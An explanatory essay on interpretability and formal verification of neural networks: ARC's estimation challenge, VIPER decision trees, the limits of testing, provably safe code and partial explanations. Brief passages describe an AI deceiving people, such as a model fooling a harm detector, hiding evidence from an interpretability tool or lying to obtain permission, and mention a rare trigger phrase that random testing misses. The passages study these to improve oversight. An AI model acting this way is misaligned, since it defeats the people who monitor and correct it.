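The principle isn't a precise mathematical claim, because the center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In 2026 its researchers tried to get around this with a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling. The squared error from N samples is proportional to 1/N, so its total over all values of N is infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. This property is exactly defined, so researchers or AI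 systems could have searched for estimators that have it.

In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in the proof language Lean. The counterexample refutes one precise form of the conjecture and makes the main form very likely false. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators to do as well as sampling, but Hilton and colleagues now have less hope of finding a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic". Finite total error would have been an imperfect substitute anyway, because some methods that spread their samples evenly also achieve it without using the network's structure.

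### Random networks

The clearest successes so far involve networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of such a network on normally distributed inputs without running the network. For wide networks, these estimates are more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice.

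The method, cumulant propagation, passes summary statistics called cumulants through the network instead of individual inputs. The first cumulants are the mean, variance and covariance, and higher ones describe how three or more neurons vary together. It starts with the cumulants of the input, estimates those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output.

For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard bell curve, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. Suppose the next layer computes

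ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂))

The difference inside has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If it followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282 because the difference doesn't follow a bell curve. A quarter of the time, both terms are zero, so the difference is exactly zero. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up many such terms, so their sum is much closer to a bell curve. Higher cumulants can correct part of the remaining error.

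Each layer adds some error, though, and the method breaks down in deep networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) asked the public for improvements. They hope to develop good methods for random networks first and then adapt them at each step of training.

### A contest that sampling led

AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran the contest with the center. A contestant submits a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The program may use sampling. All programs get the same budget of arithmetic operations, enough to run the network about 65,000 times.

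Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. A contestant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that tracking only means and variances gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Including third-order cumulants improved the estimates 46-fold in four-layer networks, but only 1.3-fold, and unreliably, in 32-layer ones. Computing fourth-order cumulants took more memory than was available.

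Calculations from the weights still helped the teams that relied on sampling. One team used them to sort the neurons into almost always off, almost always on, and uncertain, then used its samples on the uncertain ones. The survey covers only teams that published their methods, and the leading teams, whose errors were about a hundred times smaller, had not published theirs.

For Phase 2, the organizers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make cumulant propagation, which at least one team used as the basis for its entry, more competitive. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. The Phase 1 result means that sampling was still the strongest method for deep networks of modest width, even before any training. This doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which allows for better estimators than anyone has found.

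### Is the standard too strict?

These standards are stricter than the everyday meaning of "understand". Anyone who knows that the max-of-K networks attend to the largest number and copy it can predict nearly all their answers, yet a proof that relies heavily on this knowledge guarantees only about 70% accuracy. The explanations of five neurons in the 432-parameter network also add to our understanding of it, although they don't yet give a good estimate of its accuracy.

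Pragmatic interpretability researchers, who value a method for its help with particular tasks, have good reason to find this too demanding. An engineer can remove a harmful feature or correct a known error without explaining the rest of the network. Lee and colleagues fixed their counting networks after finding one missing output label, and didn't need an estimate of total accuracy.

In another way, the standards are too lenient to measure human understanding, because an estimator could match sampling by using an explanation as long and unreadable as the weights. The Alignment Research Center expects explanations of real networks to be too complex for people to understand fully. *AlgZoo* describes the center's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

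The best argument for strictness is that the unexplained part may contain the failures. The 432-parameter network gets 4.7% of inputs wrong, and the account of its five neurons doesn't identify which ones. Those inputs could matter more to a safety engineer than the other 95.3%. Language models can also do the *AlgZoo* tasks easily, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to explain a network with 432 parameters.

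But some uses don't require full understanding. The center's researchers now concentrate on matching sampling, which they generally consider easier. They do so because even partial success could help estimate the probability of rare events. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes that such estimates will eventually cover catastrophic failures that have never appeared in testing.

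## Answering safety questions with an explanation as large as the model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that matched its model perfectly would equal the model, so nobody would need the model as well. She also objects to imperfect explanations, because one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. She advises starting with a model that people can read. For example, a few simple rules about a defendant's age and number of past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that takes more than 130 inputs.

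This is good advice where a readable model performs equally well. Nobody has a readable model that writes essays or code, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely still has to answer the objection.

One description can be more useful than another with the same outputs, which the objection overlooks. For example, "the larger of a and b" and "ReLU(a − b) + b" have the same outputs, but only the first makes it obvious that swapping a and b makes no difference. A much longer translation could similarly help if its form lets people search it, divide it into parts, or prove that it never does a certain thing.

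An explanation as large as the model would fail the strictest test of interpretability, which Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls simulatability. To pass, a person must be able to work through every step of the model's calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that large decision trees and long lists of rules also fail, and can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes a model's size from the work needed for one prediction. A balanced tree with a million leaves needs only about 20 questions per prediction. A person could answer all 20 and know exactly why the tree gave that output, but would not know how it behaves on other inputs, which is usually what a safety engineer wants to know.

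### Checking a rule on an automaton

Translating a network into a finite automaton can make a new operation possible. Suppose a network filters an AI agent's commands. The symbol p means that a person has given permission, and d means that the agent wants to delete a file. Each deletion needs its own permission. Researchers extract an automaton with two states, locked and unlocked. A p unlocks it, and it lets a d through only when unlocked.

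The rule is also a small automaton, which remembers whether there is an unused permission. To check the filter, a computer runs the two side by side and explores every combination of states they can reach:

| Symbol | Filter | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| start | locked | no permission |
| p | unlocked | one unused permission |
| d | lets it through, stays unlocked | no permission |
| d | lets it through | broken |

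The filter does not lock itself again after a deletion. There are only 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of states, so the search finishes at once. Finding no violation would have proved that none exists for strings of any length. Agarwal and colleagues note that a checker which can only run the network may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens.

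However, the result is about the automaton, and the network may behave differently. Agarwal and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether a network's distribution over strings is close to that of some weighted automaton. They measure closeness by adding up the differences in probability over all strings. If the total is 0.01, the network could still produce forbidden strings with a probability of 0.005, or one in 200, even if the automaton never produces them. (The other 0.005 comes from the strings that the network produces less often to make room.)

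### A tree that plays Pong

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) is a good early example of checking an extracted model. It uses a method called VIPER to turn game-playing networks into decision trees. VIPER lets the current tree play, records the move the network would have made in each position, and trains a new tree on all the positions collected so far. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

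The choice of move matters more in some positions than in others, so VIPER weights each position by the difference between the scores that the best and worst moves lead to. If the best move leads to a score of 21 and the worst to 20, the weight is 1. If the worst leads to −21, the weight is 42, and the position appears in the training data about 42 times as often. The tree can then be less accurate where mistakes have little effect on the score. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes that won every point in testing. An older method without this weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

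The researchers then measured how far a position could change before the tree chose a different move. This took under three seconds for each of five positions. For a neural network playing the same game, a leading verification tool took 12 to 649 seconds on four positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

They also tried to prove that a tree never loses at a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games. Its rules and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, so a solver can search for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball does not return there within 40 steps. If there is no such position, the ball always returns to the upper half, where the same argument applies again, so the tree never loses.

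The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two ways, by adding one node to the tree and by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

This is a good answer to the claim that a faithful explanation is redundant. The tree played as well as the network, and its form let Bastani and colleagues find an error, repair it and prove the repair correct. But the original network didn't make this error, and they say they have no way of knowing whether it makes others. They also couldn't prove that the 769-node tree wins at the real Atari game, because they had no exact model of how that game works.

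*MAVIPER* (2022) adapts VIPER to several agents, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't give the best performance for their size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a person can't simulate the deep ones. That matters to someone who wants to read the tree, but the solver didn't require a readable one.

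### What 10,000 tests can miss

Could the researchers have carried the proof over to the network by testing how well the two agree? Suppose a network and its translation disagree on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that n random tests reveal no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3/10,000 and n = 10,000, this is about 5%. So after 10,000 tests without a disagreement, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, the limit is about 3/n:

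| Tests without a disagreement | Rate that is still possible | Disagreements in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The decompiled transformer programs in earlier experiments only had to match 90% of the time, a far weaker standard than any of these.

Even these limits apply only to inputs like the ones tested. If a model misbehaves after a particular ten-token phrase, random strings will almost never contain it, but an attacker who knows the phrase can use it every time.

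Suppose someone proves that a program extracted from a network never reveals a password, and the program agrees with the network on 10,000 random inputs. The network then reveals the password on at most about 3 in 10,000 such inputs. But an engineer could get the same limit without the program or proof by running the network on those inputs and checking its outputs for the password. For failures visible in the outputs, the proof gives a stronger guarantee only if the translation is exact or people run the program instead of the network. Engineers can still use an inexact program to choose inputs on which to test the network.

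### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose running a program instead of the network. They consider language models far too messy to verify directly. In their plan, networks would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, AI systems would rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets its specification, and secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof. Tegmark says in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that the aim is to make harm impossible, not just to try to avoid it.

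They don't expect the code to perform worse than the network. Networks learn well because a small change to a weight causes a small change in the output, so training can improve them step by step. Once training is over, they argue, this advantage no longer matters, and other software could do the same computation.

Proofs suit this plan because they are much easier to check than to find. One widely used proof system has a checker only 300 lines long. Dividing a program into parts makes proofs easier to find. If each step of a proof doubles the number of candidates, a 40-step proof has about a trillion candidates, while two 20-step proofs have about two million in total.

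Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because a computer has finitely many states. This is right in principle, but the only proof may require checking every state, which nobody could do for a large system.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. The digit-reading networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote are some evidence for this, since they were far less accurate than a trained network of the same shape.

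Tegmark and Omohundro would translate the trained network rather than start from scratch, so they could argue that its accuracy would carry over, but an exact translation may be just as complicated. The exact program for one four-layer transformer has 16 million lines, and it isn't obvious that this would be easier to verify than the network. Simplifying the program makes it more manageable but could lose some of the abilities that made the network worth translating. The plan needs a translation that is simple enough to verify and keeps the network's performance, and so far researchers have found such translations only for small networks with simple tasks.

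In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this didn't guarantee a safe landing, or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software faults account for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

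One reader replied to Dickson that some of the proposed guarantees are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That seems more realistic. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want machines to make only biological designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson's objection to that is hard to answer, because a leading simulation in 2022 covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single simple cell.

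### Proofs that no person reads

A proof can be useful even if nobody reads it, as recent work on ordinary software shows. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that a program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 10¹⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, too many to test.

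One argument can cover all inputs without treating each one separately. For example, if a program copies a message into a 100-character space only after checking that the message has at most 100 characters, the copy is safe whatever the message contains.

Smith (2026) gives the total length of the proofs in his title, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. The news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. These explanations are far longer than the programs they explain, but they are still useful because a computer can check them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it wouldn't matter if language models wrote nonsense in their proofs, since a small, trusted checker would reject it and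 make them try again. People need to trust the checker and understand the statement it has checked, but they don't need to read the proof.

If a question is precise enough for a computer to settle, a huge explanation doesn't need a human reader. But Rudin was writing about decisions such as bail, where a judge has to combine a risk score with facts the model doesn't have, and a proof that only a machine can follow wouldn't help the judge much.

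But neural networks are a harder case than these libraries, because a network's weights come with neither a specification nor a division into parts. The libraries' developers had written tests, which the project turned into exact statements to prove. They had also divided the code into functions, so Claude could work on manageable pieces.

Never crashing is also the wrong property to prove about a network. A language model consists mostly of multiplication and addition, and it produces an output for any text that fits in its context window. A proof that the software running it never crashes would rule out some attacks on the computer, but it wouldn't show whether the model might help someone build a weapon.

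### Nobody has defined "deceptive"

A checker needs an exact statement of the property to check, and nobody has written one for "deceptive" or "harmful". Lipton asks how one would write a function that measures ethics or legality. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when taken out of context. A definition of misinformation based on whether the image is real would miss it.

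This problem is familiar from ordinary software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but other evidence supports them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about programs that break rules their developers never wrote down. These errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, such as crashes. For example, an online shop could let a customer use the same voucher twice and keep running normally.

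Even a property that looks right can be too weak. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, and both the network and the tree extracted from it got perfect scores. But the score only required the pole not to fall too far. Neither controller made the system stable in the engineering sense, where it eventually settles at its goal. The researchers needed a different teacher to get a tree whose stability they could prove.

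Engineers can still specify some useful limits for an AI agent, such as never deleting a file without permission or never connecting to an unapproved address. These rules involve only actions a computer can recognize, and they don't cover an agent that gets permission by lying.

### A learned definition of catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center suggests using another AI system to recognize harm. In a simple version of its plan, a detector labels each output of a model as catastrophic or not, and training adjusts the model to make catastrophic outputs less likely. The detector could be a group of language models that investigate each output carefully. This avoids having to define harm, but a model smarter than the detector might fool it.

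Even with a perfect detector, the engineers would need to know how likely a catastrophe is, and sampling can't measure very small probabilities. In the center's example, the detector flags a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, or over 30,000 years at a million samples per second. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take only about three million samples in total.

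This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If a single rare phrase triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is a trillion times too low. An explanation of the network would therefore have to show whether the conditions share a cause. The center expects that only an algorithm will read this kind of explanation.

Winer describes a possible system in which software would monitor a model during training, record new structure as it forms, and use these records to keep improving a mechanistic estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Engineers would then train the model to lower that estimate.

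Much of this doesn't exist yet. Winer says the center doesn't fully understand any nontrivial example of using structure this way. It also has little experience with realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. He says the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align a model to. Engineers would eventually need an exact function that scores a model's behaviour, and it would have to distinguish making the world better from persuading the user that the world is better.

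### Could a network hide what it does?

Winer also discusses a more basic obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. A neural network is a kind of program, so in the worst case its weights could be scrambled too. An exact translation would still exist, but it would be as useless as the weights for finding out what the network does on untried inputs.

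If the cryptographers are right, no method can work on every possible set of weights. But this doesn't show that ordinary training scrambles networks. Researchers found the circles in the modular addition networks and the letter shares in the decompiled transformers, even though nobody had trained the networks to make them easy to find. The risk could grow if engineers train a model until an interpretability tool no longer reports a problem, because hiding the evidence is one way to get that result.

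The center's answer is to watch training, when the structure first appears, instead of starting from the finished weights. That might work for a company that trains its own model and keeps the records, but it wouldn't help someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

### The case for a partial explanation

Many researchers think that complete explanations are the wrong goal for now. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in 2025 that it was moving from full reverse engineering to more pragmatic work. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, a more recent pragmatic tool, use language models to describe another model's activations in plain sentences. The descriptions often contain invented details, so Anthropic recommends them mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers can test in other ways.

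An example from Lipton's article shows that a partial explanation can reveal a danger. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients at lower risk if they also had asthma. The likely reason is that hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, patients with asthma might lose the treatment that had protected them.

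Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal this problem, because the pattern in the data is real. A proof wouldn't reveal it either unless somebody had already thought to write a rule about asthma. But a doctor who saw that one relationship could recognize the mistake immediately, without understanding the rest of the model.

The pragmatic approach is weaker for determining whether a model contains anything dangerous. If a researcher examines a tenth of the model and finds nothing, a harmful mechanism could still be in the rest.
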